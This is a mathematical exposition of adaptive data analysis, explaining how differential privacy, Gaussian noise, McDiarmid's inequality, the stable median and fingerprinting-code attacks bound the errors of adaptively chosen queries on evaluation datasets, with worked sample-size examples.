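**From answers to conditional means.** Suppose we discard the real sample after the last answer and use Bayes' rule to draw a replacement from the conditional distribution of samples given the transcript. The replacement and the transcript then have the same joint distribution as the original sample and the transcript. So, except with probability β₀, all the answers are within α₀ of the averages on the replacement sample, even though the server gave those answers before we drew it.

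If a transcript contains an answer a that exceeds its conditional mean by more than α₀ + c, then a − q(S′) − α₀ averages more than c over replacement samples S′. This difference is at most 1 if the server keeps its answers between 0 and 1, so it must be positive, and the transcript inaccurate on the replacement sample, with probability greater than c. The same holds if the answer is too low by more than α₀ + c.

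If these transcripts had a total probability above β₀/c, the answers would be inaccurate on the replacement sample with probability above β₀, which is impossible. So with probability at least 1 − β₀/c, every answer is within α₀ + c of its conditional mean. This step does not use privacy, so it also works for a server that reports exact averages, whose answers always equal their conditional means.

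**From conditional means to population values.** Suppose first that δ = 0. By Bayes' rule,

Pr[xᵢ = x | transcript] / Pr[xᵢ = x] = Pr[transcript | xᵢ = x] / Pr[transcript].

Differential privacy limits the ratio on the right to e^ε. Reading the transcript therefore cannot make any value of an example more than e^ε times as likely as before. The conditional mean of any query is then at most e^ε · q(P), which exceeds q(P) by at most e^ε − 1. This bound holds for every transcript and for any query the analyst derives from it, even one never submitted.

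When δ is positive, a few transcripts can reveal much more. Call a transcript revealing if the conditional mean of some query in it exceeds the population value by more than e^ε − 1 + 2d, and let r be the total probability of these transcripts. For each revealing transcript, take the query with the largest excess. Define a quantity that equals this query's grade on an example x if the transcript is revealing, and 0 otherwise.

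We compare the expectation of this quantity when x is drawn from the sample behind the transcript with its expectation when x is drawn afresh from the population. The first expectation is larger by more than (e^ε − 1 + 2d) · r, by the definition of a revealing transcript. But differential privacy implies that the first is at most e^ε times the second, plus δ. Since the second is at most r, the difference is at most (e^ε − 1) · r + δ. Together, these bounds on the difference imply that r is at most δ/(2d). Transcripts whose conditional means are too low contribute at most another δ/(2d), for a total of δ/d. Adding the two distances and the two failure probabilities completes the proof.

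Jung and colleagues suggest that conditional means may also help explain why some analysts overfit less than the worst case allows. A transcript can reveal a lot about the sample but little about the queries that a particular analyst later asks. The theorem has to cover an analyst who always asks the query for which the transcript is most misleading.

### How much noise to add

The Gaussian mechanism answers each query with its sample average plus independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The evaluator has to choose a σ large enough to limit what the analyst can learn about the sample, but small enough to keep the answers useful.

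The majority vote of random guessers illustrates both problems. With exact scores, 101 guessers raised the final model's score on 1,000 questions from 0.50 to about 0.60. Noise makes the analyst choose some of the wrong guessers to reverse, which weakens the vote. The final model's expected score falls to about 0.56 with σ = 0.02 and to about 0.53 with σ = 0.05. But with σ = 0.05, noise alone has a 99% chance of moving at least one of the 102 answers by more than 0.1, compared with less than one in 10,000 with σ = 0.02.

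The sample accuracy is easy to calculate. Normal noise exceeds tσ in size with probability at most exp(−t²/2), so by the union bound all k answers are within

α₀ = σ · √(2 ln(k/β₀))

of the sample averages, except with probability β₀.

If two samples differ in one example, their averages for any one question differ by at most 1/n, so the noise has to mask a shift of that size. The privacy loss of an answer is the logarithm of the ratio between its likelihoods under the two samples. It measures how strongly the answer is evidence for one sample over the other. For a single answer, this logarithm is normally distributed, with mean at most 1/(2n²σ²) and standard deviation at most 1/(nσ).

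Over k answers the means add up to k/(2n²σ²), but the standard deviations combine to only √k/(nσ), because the noise in different answers is independent. We can set ε a few standard deviations above the mean and let δ cover the rare transcripts beyond it. Writing ρ for k/(2n²σ²), Jung and colleagues use the formula

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(√(πρ)/δ)).

When ρ is small, ε is at most about √(2k ln(1/δ))/(nσ). Here δ must be positive because normal noise is unbounded, which means a sufficiently extreme answer can be any number of times more likely under one sample than under another. Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026) note in *From Privacy to Generalization* that the Gaussian mechanism does not satisfy differential privacy with δ = 0 for any ε.

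To find the best σ, let A = √(2 ln(k/β₀)) and B = √(2 ln(1/δ)). For small ε, e^ε − 1 is about ε. If we leave out c and d for the moment, the transfer theorem bounds the population error by about

Aσ + B√k/(nσ).

Raising σ increases the first term and reduces the second. Their product is always AB√k/n, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. Each is then √(AB√k/n), and the total is at most α when

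n ≥ 4AB√k/α².

A and B grow only as square roots of logarithms, so the sample size is of order √k/α² up to logarithmic factors. The best σ is α/(2A), which hardly depends on the number of queries. With 100 queries, a tolerance of 0.1 and β₀ = 0.00001, σ is just under 0.01. An evaluator who wants to allow more queries should therefore collect more examples and leave the noise nearly unchanged.

Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* that the two factors of α have separate causes, because the noise and ε must each be smaller than α. In November 2026 they proved that a more elaborate mechanism needs only about √k/α + 1/α² examples.

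We can now put c and d back. Jung and colleagues set β₀ = δ and c = d = 2δ/β, where β is the failure probability the evaluator will accept. The theorem's failure probability is then exactly β, and c + 2d takes up 6δ/β of the tolerance. With β = 0.05 and δ = 0.00001, that is 0.0012. Making δ ten times smaller reduces it to 0.00012 and increases B by only about 10%, so dividing by c and d in the theorem loses little when the Gaussian mechanism is used.

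The constant 4AB matters more. In the running case, it is large enough that sample splitting needs fewer examples than the differential privacy bound for 100 queries, but not for 10,000.

### Earlier proofs and their rates

The first proof, by Dwork and colleagues, gave a sample size of order √k/α^2.5. They compared high powers of the sample average with the same powers on a fresh sample. The m-th power of an average is itself the average, over all ways of picking m examples, of the product of their grades. With δ = 0, replacing m examples changes any probability by a factor of at most e^(mε), so the expected m-th power is at most e^(mε) times its value on a fresh sample. Large deviations would make high powers much larger, so this bound shows that large deviations are rare.

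A positive δ causes trouble in this proof, because m is roughly proportional to 1/α and the δ term gets divided by numbers that can be exponentially small in m. To compensate, Dwork and colleagues set

δ = exp(−4 ln(8/β)/α).

In the running case, δ is about 10⁻⁸⁸, even for a single query. The noise needed for privacy grows with √(ln(1/δ)), which is now proportional to 1/√α. This accounts for the extra half power of α in the rate.

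Bassily and colleagues removed it with a monitor, an imaginary algorithm with access to the population. Suppose the mechanism gives an inaccurate answer with probability β. The monitor runs the whole interaction between mechanism and analyst about 1/β times, each time on an independent sample, and outputs the query with the largest population error and that query's run number. With constant probability, at least one run contains an inaccurate answer, so the monitor outputs a query that was answered inaccurately. Since each example affects only one run, the monitor is as private as the mechanism. But by a version of the one-query lemma for T samples, the expected gap between the chosen query's average on its own sample and its population value is at most e^ε − 1 + Tδ. If the mechanism's answers are also close to the sample averages, the monitor cannot output queries with large population errors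 that often, so the mechanism's failure probability must be below β.

Repeating the interaction T times multiplies δ by T but leaves ε unchanged. Bassily and colleagues stress that this is crucial, because the sample size grows in proportion to 1/ε but only with a power of the logarithm of 1/δ. Their theorem requires δ = αβ/32, about 0.00016 in the running example. The sample size then falls to order √k/α². The later proof by Jung and colleagues gives the same rate. Allouah and Duchi still use the theorem, together with Gaussian noise, in their 2026 benchmark analysis.

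However, the monitor proof has much larger constants. It requires ε = α/64 and a sample tolerance of α/8, which for the Gaussian mechanism raises the constant in 4AB√k/α² from 4 to 512. Numerical optimisation offsets part of this increase, but Jung and colleagues consider a large overhead unavoidable with this technique. Their own proof avoids it by comparing the answers directly with the population values, without first showing, as the monitor argument does, that private queries have similar averages on the sample and in the population.

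Forms of stability weaker than differential privacy wouldn't give the same result. Learning theorists had long known that an algorithm generalises if replacing one training example barely changes the quality of its output. But Dwork and colleagues point out that post-processing can destroy this kind of stability, so a stable server wouldn't guarantee that the analyst's choices are stable. Running several stable algorithms in sequence may also destroy it.

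Bassily and colleagues also consider a condition that limits the total variation distance, which is the most that the probability of any event can change when one example changes. This condition still holds after post-processing and is enough to prove a version of the one-query lemma. But its stability parameter grows in proportion to k over k answers, and they use it to bound only the average error. For a condition based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio, the stability parameter grows with √k. Its bounds on the probability of a large error are still weaker than those from differential privacy, because they shrink polynomially instead of exponentially.

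### How small δ has to be

In the transfer theorem, δ adds δ/d to the failure probability. Since 2d has to fit within the tolerance, this term is at least 20 times δ when the tolerance is 0.1. *On the Generalization Properties of Differential Privacy* (Nissim and Stemmer, 2015) shows with a simple counterexample that no proof can reduce the term to about δ, even though δ looks like the probability that privacy fails.

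A procedure divides the sample into ten equal blocks. For each block separately, it publishes all the examples with probability δ and otherwise publishes none. It then outputs a query that is 1 on every published example and 0 on everything else. Changing one example can affect the output only if its block is published, which happens with probability δ, so the procedure is (0, δ)-differentially private.

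If the examples come from a continuous distribution, this query has a population value of 0. But if the procedure publishes even one block, the query's sample average is at least 0.1. Each of the ten blocks is published with probability δ, so the probability of an error of at least 0.1 is about 10δ. With 1/α blocks, the probability of an error of at least α is about δ/α, and Nissim and Stemmer prove that this probability is at least δ/(2α).

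They also proved a nearly matching upper bound. If n is at least (2/ε²) · ln(8/δ), then for any (ε, δ)-differentially private procedure that selects a yes-or-no query,

Pr[|q(S) − q(P)| > 13ε] ≤ (2δ/ε) · ln(2/ε).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the right-hand side is about 10⁻⁷. The corresponding bound from Dwork and colleagues, 8δ^ε, is greater than 6 for these values, so it places no limit on a probability. Bassily and colleagues later removed the logarithm, proving that an error of 18ε or more has probability below δ/ε when n is large enough. Together with the counterexample, this shows that δ/ε is the right order.

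An evaluator should set δ well below αβ, but δ only has to be below 1/n when the aim is to protect people's privacy. Setting δ = 1/n permits publishing one random example. This would seriously breach one person's privacy, but a query fitted to that example has a sample average only 1/n too high. With a million examples, the theorem still applies at δ = 0.00001, which is ten times 1/n.

Guarantees about more than averages can need a smaller δ. Lampert and colleagues study approximate max-information, which limits how much more likely any joint event involving the sample and the output can be than if the two were independent. They prove that (ε, δ)-differential privacy gives no finite limit if the failure probability allowed by the definition is below nδ.

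A procedure that publishes one random example from the sample with probability nδ, and nothing otherwise, shows why. It is (0, δ)-differentially private. If its output had instead come from an independent sample from a continuous distribution, the probability that it contained an example from the original sample would be 0, so no finite factor can relate the two probabilities. The Gaussian mechanism never publishes an example outright, and Lampert and colleagues obtain a finite limit for it at every positive failure probability by working with the noise itself instead of with ε and δ.

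## How query sensitivity trades against the number of queries

The bounds so far concern statistical queries, whose sensitivity is 1/n. Evaluators also measure other quantities. The score of the best of 20 models changes by at most 1/n when one example changes, because no model's score changes by more than that. The share of answer pairs that are near-duplicates has sensitivity 2/n, because each example belongs to n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If grades run from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, their average has sensitivity 5/n.

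The population value of such a query is its expectation on a fresh sample of n examples, q(Pⁿ). For an average, this equals q(P), but for other queries it may not be what the evaluator wants to know. If 20 models guess independently at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the expected best score is about 0.53, although every model is right half the time on new questions. The bounds below limit how far an answer can be from 0.53, but they do not correct the 0.03 difference between that value and the models' true accuracy.

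### McDiarmid's inequality

In 1989 Colin McDiarmid extended Hoeffding's inequality to any query that depends only a little on each example. If changing example i alone can move a fixed query by at most Δᵢ, then

Pr[|q(S) − q(Pⁿ)| ≥ α] ≤ 2 exp(−2α² / (Δ₁² + … + Δₙ²)).

The examples must be independent, but they need not all come from the same distribution. If every Δᵢ equals Δ, the sum is nΔ². By the union bound, k fixed queries are then all within

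Δ · √(n ln(2k/β)/2)

of their population values, except with probability β. With Δ = 1/n this is Hoeffding's bound again.

We can prove the inequality by revealing the examples one at a time. Let Vᵢ be the expected value of the query given the first i examples, so that V₀ is the population value and Vₙ is the value on the sample. Given the earlier examples, the step Vᵢ − Vᵢ₋₁ has expectation zero and stays within an interval of length Δᵢ. Hoeffding's lemma therefore bounds the expectation of exp(λ(Vᵢ − Vᵢ₋₁)) by exp(λ²Δᵢ²/8). The steps may depend on one another, but this bound holds whatever the earlier examples were, so we can still multiply the n bounds. The rest of the proof is the same as Hoeffding's.

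### The same queries under differential privacy

Jung and colleagues also extend their transfer theorem to Δ-sensitive queries. Under the same conditions as before, all answers are within

α₀ + c + (e^ε − 1 + 4d) · nΔ

of the population values, except with probability β₀/c + δ/d. For an average, nΔ is 1, and the only change from the earlier theorem is that 4d replaces 2d.

The proof uses the same steps Vᵢ − Vᵢ₋₁. Given the transcript, their expectations may be nonzero, but when δ = 0, privacy limits each one to (e^ε − 1)Δ, so their sum over n steps is at most (e^ε − 1)nΔ. This bound grows with n because an adaptive analyst may have arranged for all the small biases to point the same way. In McDiarmid's setting the steps partly cancel, so the total error grows only with √n.

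The term β₀/c applies when no answer is wrong by more than 1. If errors can be as large as R, the term becomes Rβ₀/c. Choosing a smaller β₀ offsets the factor R and increases the noise bound only slightly, because that bound depends on β₀ only through the square root of the logarithm of 1/β₀.

The Gaussian mechanism now has to hide a shift of Δ in each answer. With A and B standing for the same logarithmic factors as before, the noise contributes about ABΔ√k/ε to the error and the bias about nΔε. Their sum is

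Δ · (nε + AB√k/ε).

It is smallest when the two terms are equal, at ε = √(AB√k/n), where it comes to

2√(AB) · Δ√n · k^(1/4).

The best privacy parameter ε does not depend on the query sensitivity Δ. If queries become twice as sensitive, the server doubles the noise to keep the same privacy guarantee, and the error doubles.

### What a more sensitive query costs

In both bounds, the error is Δ√n multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of queries, k. For fixed queries, this factor is √(ln(2k/β)/2), which rises from 2.0 to 2.5 as k goes from 100 to 10,000. For adaptive queries, it is 2√(AB)·k^(1/4). Over the same range, k^(1/4) rises from 3.2 to 10, and the constant 2√(AB) is about 10 when β₀ and δ are 0.00001.

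For a given test size and tolerance, the number of queries k that the adaptive bound allows is proportional to 1/Δ⁴, ignoring logarithms. Doubling the sensitivity Δ therefore divides the number of queries by 16. A test just large enough for 16,000 adaptive queries graded from 0 to 1 can handle only about 1,000 graded from 0 to 2.

For fixed queries the number is

k = (β/2) · exp(2α²/(nΔ²)),

and doubling Δ divides the exponent by four. With 1,000 examples and a tolerance of 0.1, this reduces the number of fixed queries from 12 million to three. With 10,000 examples, more than 10²⁰ fixed queries remain. When the queries are averages, quadrupling the number of examples makes up for doubled grades under either bound.

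For queries with values between 0 and 1, both bounds become useless when Δ reaches about 1/√n. McDiarmid's inequality then bounds the error of a single fixed query only by 1.36, which is more than the whole range. Some queries with this sensitivity do vary widely. For example, if a model guesses at random on n yes-or-no questions, the query could be (number of correct answers − n/2)/√n + 1/2, clipped to between 0 and 1. Changing one example changes this query by at most 1/√n, but its standard deviation is about 0.36 however large n is.

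The factor k^(1/4) comes from adding independent noise to each answer, and a better mechanism exists for statistical queries. The sample size that Gribelyuk and colleagues proved sufficient corresponds to an error of about 1/√n + √k/n, again ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 examples and 10,000 queries, that error is about 0.02, compared with 0.1 for k^(1/4)/√n. When the second term dominates, doubling the range of the grades divides the number of queries possible at the same error by four instead of 16. Their theorem covers only averages, so it doesn't improve on the k^(1/4) bound for other Δ-sensitive queries.

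Counting all k queries can also exaggerate how adaptive an analysis is. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that computes, from an analysis's code, an upper limit on its rounds of adaptivity, the length of the longest chain of queries in which each depends on the one before. In one experiment, a program measured how 400 attributes correlated with a label and then ran one query built from the results. This took 401 queries but only two rounds, and sample splitting gave the lowest error. In another experiment, each of 400 queries depended on earlier results, and Gaussian noise reduced the error.

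For k queries asked in r rounds on a sample of size n, Liu and colleagues quote an error bound of order r√(ln k)/√n. At 10,000 queries, ignoring constants, this is smaller than k^(1/4)/√n for up to three rounds. An evaluator who knows where each round ends can split the sample and use a separate part for each round. This replaces r with √r, which keeps the bound smaller for up to about ten rounds.

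### Accuracy on a subgroup

Suppose an evaluator builds a test of n questions with a fixed quota of n/10 in Spanish and wants to measure a model's accuracy on the Spanish questions. Replacing one Spanish question with another can change this accuracy by 10/n, so the query's sensitivity is ten times that of overall accuracy. If we put Δ = 10/n into McDiarmid's inequality, the required test is 100 times as long. In the running case, a single fixed query would need 18,445 questions instead of 185.

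Most of that increase is unnecessary. Replacing a non-Spanish question does not change the Spanish accuracy, so Δᵢ is 10/n for the n/10 Spanish questions and 0 for the rest. The sum of squares in McDiarmid's inequality is then 10/n instead of 100/n, and 1,850 questions are enough. Of these, 185 are in Spanish, the same number that Hoeffding's inequality requires for a separate Spanish test.

The same correction applies to the privacy bound. In its proof, each example contributes a bias of at most (e^ε − 1)Δᵢ, and here the Δᵢ add up to 1, whereas nΔ is 10. The noise must still hide a change of 10/n. Together, these facts mean that the adaptive bound also requires ten times as many questions, rather than 100 times as many.

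The quota has to be fixed because a sample could otherwise contain only one Spanish question. Replacing that question with another Spanish one could change the Spanish accuracy from 0 to 1, so the sensitivity would be 1 however long the test is.

An evaluator who knows that a tenth of the population is Spanish can ask a different query, which equals the grade on Spanish questions and 0 on all others. Its sensitivity is 1/n, but its population value is only a tenth of the Spanish accuracy, so the tolerance must shrink from 0.1 to 0.01, and Hoeffding's inequality again requires 18,445 questions. Bernstein's inequality requires at most 6,886, because the query's variance cannot exceed 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A similar saving for adaptive queries requires a method that uses the variance.

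### Noise scaled to the variance

Low-variance queries are common in model development. If two versions of a model get the same grade on 98% of questions, the difference between their grades is zero on those questions. The difference can range from −1 to 1, but its variance is at most 0.02, compared with a maximum of 1 for a query with that range. Noise calibrated to the sensitivity does not depend on the variance, so it can be much larger than the sampling error.

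Feldman and Steinke's variance-calibrated mechanism computes the average and the variance s² of the grades on the sample, then adds normal noise to the average. With t = n√(2 ln(2k)/k), the variance of the noise is the larger of s²/t and k/n². Without the k/n² minimum, a query whose grades were all the same on the sample would get an exact answer.

This mechanism does not satisfy differential privacy with useful parameters, because one unusual example can move the average by far more than the noise hides. Feldman and Steinke instead average the effect over all examples. Removing an example whose grade is g away from the mean shifts the mean by about g/n. For two normal distributions with the same variance v and means h apart, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is h²/(2v). The average of g² over the sample is s², so with noise of variance s²/t the average divergence is about

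(s²/n²) / (2s²/t) = t/(2n²).

The spread of the query cancels out. A few unusual examples may be badly exposed, which would be unacceptable for privacy, but an average over thousands of examples hardly depends on them.

These divergences add up over adaptive queries, and they limit how much information the transcript contains about the sample. Feldman and Steinke deduce that if we divide each error by τ times the query's standard deviation, or by τ² if that is larger, the largest ratio among the k answers has an expectation of at most 4. Here

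τ = √(√(2k ln(2k))/n).

Apart from logarithms, each answer is as accurate as an average over n/√k fresh examples.

Since this theorem bounds only an expectation, an evaluator who accepts a 5% failure probability has to use Markov's inequality, which raises the constant from 4 to 80. For 100 queries with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.1, the guarantee requires about 5.2 million examples. If the standard deviation is 0.05, it requires about 52,000, still more than the 41,500 that sample splitting needs without any assumption about the variance.

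Shenfeld and Ligett, in *Generalization in the Face of Adaptivity*, proved in 2023 that the ordinary Gaussian mechanism already has variance-dependent guarantees, and that these hold with high probability. If all queries have range b and variance at most σ², the sample size is, up to logarithms, of order

√k · max(b/α, σ²/α²),

where the analysis through differential privacy gives √k · b²/α². For the two similar models, b is 2 and σ² is 0.02. At a tolerance of 0.1, the factor multiplying √k falls from 400 to 20, and at 0.01 it falls from 40,000 to 200.

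Like the proof of the transfer theorem, this proof starts from the conditional mean of a query q given the transcript. Let K(x) be the factor by which the transcript changes the probability that an example in the sample has the value x. The conditional mean is then the population average of K(x)q(x). Since K(x) averages 1 over the population, the difference between the conditional mean and the population mean of q is the covariance of q and K, so its size is at most the standard deviation of q times the standard deviation of K.

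Suppose half the questions in the population are hard, and a transcript makes hard questions 10% more likely to be in the sample and easy ones 10% less likely. K, the factor by which the transcript changes a question's probability, then has a standard deviation of 0.1. A query's conditional mean can differ from its population mean by at most 0.05 if the query has a standard deviation of 0.5, and by at most 0.01 if it has a standard deviation of 0.1. Differential privacy limits K for every possible example and query, while Shenfeld and Ligett need only limit its typical spread for the queries the analyst actually asks.

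The result also covers grades with no upper or lower limit, if their distribution's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Such queries have infinite sensitivity, so the transfer theorem gives no guarantee for them. However, the evaluator must choose the noise from a variance limit set in advance. A limit that is too high for a query makes its answer noisier than necessary, while one that is too low lets the answer reveal too much, which makes later answers less reliable. Shenfeld and Ligett prove these guarantees only for averages and leave open whether they extend to other low-sensitivity queries.

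### The stable median

Some statistics, such as a median, can have a sensitivity of 1 even though they hardly vary from one large sample to the next. *Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median* (Feldman and Steinke, 2017) gives a mechanism that does not use the statistic's sensitivity. The mechanism divides the n examples into groups of t and computes the statistic separately on each group. It then uses a differentially private procedure to return a value near the middle of the results.

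Each example belongs to only one group, so changing one example changes only one of the n/t results. That result may move from one end of the scale to the other, but the number of results below any given value changes by at most one. A private procedure can therefore choose among candidate answers at random, strongly favouring those with about as many results below them as above.

With high probability, every answer lies between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the statistic's distribution on t fresh examples. By Chebyshev's inequality, this range is within two standard deviations of the mean. Answering k queries requires on the order of √k groups, up to logarithmic factors, so each answer is about as accurate as one from n/√k fresh examples. If a classifier is wrong on a small share p of questions, the error in its estimated accuracy is on the order of √(p/t), compared with √(1/t) for noise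 scaled to the sensitivity. With p = 0.01, the error is ten times smaller.

A server using this method has to restrict answers to a finite list of values, such as multiples of 0.001, but the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. A more serious drawback is that the server computes each statistic from t examples, and some statistics are biased on small samples. For example, the best score among 20 random guessers averages about 0.53 on 1,000 questions but about 0.63 on 50. If the server divides 1,000 questions into groups of 50, it will accurately estimate 0.63 rather than 0.53.

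Feldman and Steinke make the same comparison for the lowest loss that any model in a family can achieve. Adding noise to the value on the full sample keeps the bias small, but the amount of noise depends on the full range of the loss. The stable median's error depends on the actual spread, but its bias is larger by a factor of about k^(1/4), so neither method is always better.

### Queries assumed only to be concentrated

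Another approach drops the assumptions about sensitivity and independence, and assumes only that each query would be accurate if the analyst had fixed it in advance. A query is concentrated if its average on a fresh sample is within η of the population value, except with probability γ. For independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this for every statistical query, with η only slightly larger than 1/√n when γ is small.

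An assumption of this kind is necessary when examples may be correlated. Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries*, describe two populations in which all examples in a sample share the same value. That value is equally likely to be 0 or 1/2 in the first population, which has mean 1/4, and equally likely to be 1/2 or 1 in the second, which has mean 3/4. A server whose sample contains only halves cannot determine which mean is correct, even for a single fixed query.

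When queries are concentrated, exact averages are accurate by assumption, so fixed queries are easy to answer. Rapoport and colleagues prove that a server that adds noise can answer about 1/η² adaptive queries to within a constant tolerance, as long as that number is below 1/γ. When η is near 1/√n, this is about n queries, compared with about n² for the same kind of server when the examples are independent.

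The proof compares the real server with an imaginary one that adds the same noise to the population values. The imaginary server's answers reveal nothing about the sample, so the analyst's queries can be treated as fixed in advance. Except with probability kγ, all k queries then have sample values within η of their population values, and the two servers' answers differ by at most η before noise is added. The difference between their transcripts grows with √k · η, so the transcripts remain similar for up to about 1/η² queries. When examples are independent, the noise needs to hide only the effect of one example, 1/n, instead of a shift of 1/√n in the whole average.

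They also show that no server of this kind can do much better. In their construction, each sample contains 1/η distinct items, each repeated ηn times, and a single random index determines all of them. Each of the analyst's queries is zero except on the candidates for one of these items, so its average always lies between 0 and η, which makes the query concentrated.

In each query the analyst gives those candidates random values of 0 or 1 and records which candidates' values correlate with the server's answers. After about 1/η² queries, up to a logarithmic factor, the analyst can identify the candidate in the sample. Because one index determines the whole sample, the analyst can then ask a query that is 1 on the sample and 0 elsewhere. Adding more noise does not prevent this if the answers must stay within a bounded range. The result leaves open whether a mechanism that does something other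 than add independent noise could answer more than n queries.

### Proving concentration through privacy

A mechanism that ignores the sample and always outputs the same query is differentially private for every ε and δ. Theorems about privately chosen queries therefore also apply to fixed ones. Nissim and Stemmer (2017), in *Concentration Bounds for High Sensitivity Functions Through Differential Privacy*, credit this observation to Thomas Steinke and Jonathan Ullman. They start from the bound that Bassily and colleagues proved for privately chosen queries. For a Δ-sensitive query and n of at least ln(4ε/δ)/ε², it reads

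Pr[|q(S) − q(Pⁿ)| ≥ 18εΔn] < δ/ε.

For a fixed query we can choose ε and δ freely. Setting δ = 4ε · exp(−ε²n) and α = 18εΔn gives a failure probability below

4 exp(−α²/(324nΔ²)).

This is McDiarmid's inequality with worse constants. In the running case, it requires about 142,000 examples for a single query, while McDiarmid's inequality requires 185. Jung and colleagues have a sharper theorem for δ = 0, which requires 738 examples when ε is also 0. It is less useful as an alternative proof because it relies on Azuma's inequality, which bounds a sum of steps in much the same way as McDiarmid's argument.

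The privacy argument considers T independent samples, as the monitor proof does, but uses no such inequality. If large deviations have probability at least 1/T, at least one sample probably has one. A differentially private procedure can pick a sample whose deviation is within about (2Δ/ε) ln T of the largest by choosing samples with probabilities that rise exponentially with their deviations. Privacy also limits the expected deviation on the chosen sample to about 2εΔn. Together, these bounds imply that the largest deviation is typically no more than about 2εΔn + (2Δ/ε) ln T. Setting ln T = ε²n makes this 4εΔn, so larger deviations must have probability below about exp(−ε²n).

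Nissim and Stemmer extend this argument to fixed queries whose sensitivity is high but which a single example rarely changes by much. Choose a threshold λ to play the role of Δ, replace one example with a fresh draw, and count the resulting change only if it exceeds λ. If the expectation of this quantity is at most κ, then for large enough n,

Pr[|q(S) − q(Pⁿ)| ≥ 18ελn] < 14κ/(ελ).

One example is the number of triangles in a random network. With 10,000 people and a probability of 0.001 that any two are linked, about 167 triangles are expected, but a single new link could create up to 9,998. McDiarmid's inequality gives no useful bound here, while the new bound shows that large deviations become rare as such networks grow. Researchers already had a much stronger bound for triangles, but the method behind the new bound also works for some queries with infinite variance, where Chebyshev's inequality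 does not apply.

These results hold only for fixed queries. Nissim and Stemmer prove that privacy does not protect an analyst who chooses a high-sensitivity query after looking at the data. In their counterexample, each example consists of a very large number of coin flips, recorded as +1 or −1. Each coin has a query that equals B or −B if the coin's total over the sample is past a threshold improbably far from zero, and 0 otherwise. For any coin fixed in advance, the query is almost certainly 0. But with enough coins, some total passes the threshold, and a differentially private procedure can find such a coin with probability at least 1/2. The error is then B, which can be as large as we like. Privacy keeps that coin's average close to zero, but the query turns a small excess over the threshold into a large error.

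A pass-or-fail certificate has the same weakness. Suppose a server certifies any model that scores above 0.8 on 1,000 questions. A fixed model with a population value of 0.75 passes roughly once in 10,000 tests, but an adaptive developer may find a model with the same population value that scores 0.801 on this sample. That score is within the tolerance of 0.1, but the certificate is wrong. The server can instead add noise to the accuracy, which has sensitivity 1/n, release the result, and apply the pass mark to it. If the released answers are within 0.1 of the population values, a pass mark of 0.9 ensures that every certified model has a population value of at least 0.8.

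## Lower bounds, and the methods that approach them

The Gaussian mechanism needs about √k/α² examples to answer k adaptive queries, and a better mechanism might need fewer. A lower bound shows that every mechanism with too few examples fails against some analyst on some population. The majority vote of random guessers defeats a mechanism that reports exact averages, but it is much less effective against one that adds noise, so it doesn't prove such a bound. The theorem on deterministic mechanisms doesn't cover those that use randomness. A general lower bound needs an attack that succeeds against every possible rule for computing answers.

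Every mechanism needs at least on the order of 1/α² examples to answer within α of the population value, even for one fixed query, so this part of the bound doesn't depend on adaptivity. Suppose a model is right on either 39% or 61% of questions. An answer within 0.1 of the population value is enough to tell which. But the score on n questions has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n, which must be well below 0.1 for the mechanism to tell the two cases apart reliably. Halving the tolerance therefore quadruples the number of questions needed.

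The rest of the bound depends on the number of possible examples, written |X|. If |X| is small, adaptivity can do little harm. With ten possible examples there are only 1,024 different yes-or-no queries, and by Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, 532 draws are enough for all of them at once in the running case. With more possible examples, a sample of the same size is inaccurate on more queries, which the analyst can exploit.

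Until recently, the best general lower bound was of order

min(√k, √log|X|)/α + 1/α².

For k = 10,000 queries at a tolerance of α = 0.1, with a very large |X|, this lower bound comes to 1,100 examples before constants, while √k/α² comes to 10,000. For years nobody knew whether the bound was too weak or the mechanisms used more examples than necessary.

### Finding the sample with fingerprinting codes

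The attack behind the first term comes from a method for catching film pirates. A company hides a different pattern of marks in each customer's copy of a film. Several customers may combine their copies into a pirated one, but wherever all their copies have the same mark, the pirated copy has it too. If the marks are well designed, the company can trace the pirated copy to at least one of those customers. Such a set of marks is called a fingerprinting code. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) uses fingerprinting codes to attack servers that answer adaptive queries.

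In their attack, the possible examples correspond to the customers, and the server's sample corresponds to the pirates. Each query marks every example +1 or −1, and the server's answers, rounded to +1 or −1, form the pirated copy. If a query is +1 on the whole population, an accurate server has to answer close to +1. If the server has access only to the marks on its own examples, it has to base its answers on those marks, so the answers gradually reveal which examples are in its sample.

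*Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) detects this by keeping a score for every example. For each query, the analyst picks a probability p at random and marks each example +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. Because p changes from query to query, the server can't determine the population average without using its sample. After each answer, an example's score goes up if its mark agrees with the answer and down if it doesn't. The analyst scales these steps to have mean 0 and variance 1 for any example the server doesn't hold.

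After k queries, an example outside the sample typically has a score of about √k, positive or negative. The scores of the n examples in the sample together rise by at least a constant amount per query on average, so a typical member's score is about k/n. This exceeds √k once k is larger than n², so with 1,000 examples in the sample, the analyst needs on the order of a million queries.

As soon as an example's score passes a threshold, the analyst gives that example the value 0 in all later queries, so it can no longer help the server. Steinke and Ullman compare this to a television company that cancels a pirate's subscription in the middle of a series. The server then has to rely on its remaining examples, whose scores rise faster. Eventually it has no useful examples left and can only guess.

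Hardt and Ullman's original attack needed about n³ queries, because it started a new code of about n² queries for each example it had to find. Steinke and Ullman reduced the total to about n² by carrying the scores forward instead of starting over. They also removed a logarithmic factor by allowing the analyst to accuse up to one in a thousand innocent examples, which hardly changes the population averages.

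The attack works even against very weak accuracy guarantees. On the scale from −1 to 1, Steinke and Ullman require the server's answers only to be within 0.99 of the population value, and only on some fixed share of the queries that is greater than one half. A server that ignored its data and always answered 0 would always be within 1.

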